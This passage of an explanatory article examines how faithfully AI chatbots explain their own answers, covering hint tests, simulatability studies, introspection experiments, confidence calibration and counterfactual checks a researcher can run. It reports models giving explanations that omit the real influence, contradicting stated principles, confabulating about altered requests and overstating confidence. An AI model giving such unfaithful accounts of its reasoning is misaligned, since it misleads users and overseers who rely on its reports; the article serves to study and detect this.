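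The plausible reasons are closer to what could happen in research, and disclosure rates for them ranged from 14% to 71%. Many explanations were still false, but these results don't support a general claim that models hide their reasons. The researchers also inserted thoughts that the models would rarely have produced themselves, and models may be better at reporting their usual reasoning.

### Explanations that help predict answers

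Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reason in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that if an explanation describes how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

One example involves two patients whose descriptions differ only in age. Suppose a model's answer for the younger patient is "no heart disease". A second model, the predictor, receives this answer and must predict the first model's answer for the older patient. Without other information, it will probably predict "no heart disease" again.

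Suppose the first model's explanation is that the younger patient's age makes heart disease unlikely. The predictor can then infer that the first model might answer differently for an older patient. If the first model's answer for the older patient is heart disease, the explanation has helped the predictor. An explanation that mentioned only normal blood pressure would have given the predictor no reason to change its guess, even though age decided the answer.

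The measure is called normalized simulatability gain. It is the share of the predictor's possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right in 80 of 100 cases without explanations and 86 with them, its errors fall from 20 to 14, a gain of 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made its predictions less accurate.

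Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair differed in only one or two features, and they came from seven data sets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five models served as predictors, and every tested model's explanations helped them on average. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

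This is strong evidence that explanations are informative. The study covers many current models and uses ordinary cases without tricks, and its conclusion held when the researchers used different predictors or gave them reasoning traces instead of explanations. It also avoids a growing problem with hint tests, which measure almost nothing if a model no longer follows hints. In a summary of the research, Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had started to ignore hints reliably and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models still follow hints, though, as Mehta's trials show.

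The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models, so models with no inside knowledge of the one they were explaining provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. This could be because different models use similar criteria, so a sensible guess by one often fits another.

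Explanations can also mislead. For 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these cases "egregious unfaithfulness". Very small models had the highest rates, while large commercial models had rates between about 6% and 8%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

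### How both results can be true

The hint tests and the prediction test measure different influences. A model assessing a patient for heart disease may accurately report that it relied on age and chest pain, which doctors also mention in their explanations, but leave out the user's remark that the patient was probably healthy. The prediction test gives credit for the accurate part. A hint test checks only whether the model mentions the user's remark, and only in cases where that remark changed the answer.

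They also summarise their results differently. The prediction test gives an average over thousands of ordinary cases, and even the largest gain, 36.5%, left most of the predictors' errors in place. Variation between runs made some of those errors unavoidable. But Mayne and colleagues estimate that perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's usual answers would have produced a gain of 77.8%, more than twice the 35.6% from its explanations.

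An explanation can be wrong about how a model reached its answer and still help predict its answers. Someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 would correctly predict its answers to simple sums. The mistake would matter only where carrying the 1 and the model's actual method give different results, for example if the model's rough estimate were too far off.

A model's explanation is a reasonable guide to the ordinary criteria behind its answer but a poor way to rule out an influence. If a chatbot says it preferred randomised trials, that may well be true, but its claim that a researcher's opinion did not affect its selection needs a separate test. Developers in 2026 generally took a similar view of reasoning traces, regarding them as still informative enough to be worth monitoring but not as a complete record of how a model reached its answer.

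### Whether models can observe their own workings

The small advantage of self-explanations raises the question of whether models can introspect. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares introspection to knowing that one is hungry. People can tell they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from outward signs. A model would have similar privileged access if its reports about itself drew on information that an outside observer could not get from the same text.

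Evidence is mixed on whether a model can describe itself better than another model can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when other researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. A model can also name the temperature setting that produced its text, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that a different model can infer the setting equally well from the text.

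A more direct test is concept injection, in which researchers add the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity while it is running and ask the model whether it notices anything. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that some Claude models could detect this more often than chance would explain. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a control that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without injecting anything. Four downloadable models often reported an injection anyway. Singh and colleagues conclude that these models could tell that something was unusual but not that someone had altered their internal state. They could not repeat the test on the Claude model because nobody outside Anthropic has access to it.

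*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that a model's reports about itself can depend on what happens inside it. The study changed the model's internal state but not the visible text, and the model's reports changed too. But such reports are not always accurate. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) altered the internal state of six models that had been asked for a haiku. When told to quote the request, the models named a topic the user had not asked for.

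None of these experiments involved asking a model why it had ranked one paper above another. Even if models can detect some changes in their internal state, there is no evidence yet that this ability extends to the choices a researcher would ask about.

### "How sure are you?"

Stated confidence is easier to test, because researchers can compare it with how often the model is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were almost impossible to answer, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, so a model had to recognise when it was guessing to score well.

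They used the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time gives 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest probabilities, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

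The best models' tie with the volunteer overstates how well they judged their own answers, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time. The volunteer's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much better. But one volunteer's results are weak evidence about people in general.

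Models can be far too confident about longer and harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average estimate of its chance of solving each one was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%).

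Part of this gap may come from how the problems were chosen. The model kept only problems with high estimates, so the list will contain many that it overrated. Its estimates might be less inflated for problems someone else chose, though a gap this large is unlikely to disappear completely.

The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it gave at least a 75% chance and 5 of the other 70. With so few solved problems, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. But in the full ranking, a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation.

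*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models usually state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities they assign to their tokens are a better guide to whether an answer is right, but most chatbot users can't see them.

A researcher can ask for a confidence rating next to each claim and check the claims with the lowest ratings first. Requesting the ratings with the answer is better than asking "are you sure?" afterwards, which can make a model abandon a correct answer. The researcher can also check a sample of claims to see how accurate the ratings are. If 12 of 20 claims rated at 90% are right, a 90% rating from that chatbot on that subject means something closer to 60%.

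### Checking a reason by changing the request

A chatbot's choice of sources depends partly on its search tool, because the chatbot can choose only from the pages it received. Researchers can check the session record for papers that the chatbot found and left out. To test why it chose some of the papers it received over others, they can run a small version of the experiments above, called a counterfactual check. They change one feature of the request and see whether the answer changes.

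Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot ten abstracts on naps and memory, each with its authors' university, and asks for the three strongest studies. Its picks include a trial from a famous university, which it says it chose for the trial's careful design. The researcher then copies the list, changing only that trial's university to a little-known one. Because answers vary between runs, the researcher submits each list ten times, each time in a new conversation.

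| Times the trial was among the three, original list | Times it was among the three, changed list | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | The university's name affected the choice, and the explanation left it out |
| 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | No sign that the name mattered |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Too close to tell without more runs |

The researcher can also test a reason the chatbot did give. If it says it chose the trial for its large sample, the researcher can reduce the number of participants in the abstract and ask again. If the chatbot still picks the trial as often as before, sample size was probably not decisive. The researcher can make other simple changes too, such as moving the trial from the top of the list to the bottom or adding "I think naps help" to the request.

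Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models contradicted themselves by giving the same answer to both, with a reasonable-sounding argument each time. The researchers found signs that these models simply leaned towards "yes" or "no". The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning trace. These are older models, and the low rates for the better ones suggest that contradictions this plain are now rare.

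A counterfactual check can reveal only the influences that someone thinks to test. A feature may also matter only when two papers are otherwise about equally good, so finding "no change" on one list may not hold for another. The check works best on a fixed set of documents, because new search results could also change the answer. The researcher should delete the altered abstracts after testing so that a false university or sample size does not end up in the review.
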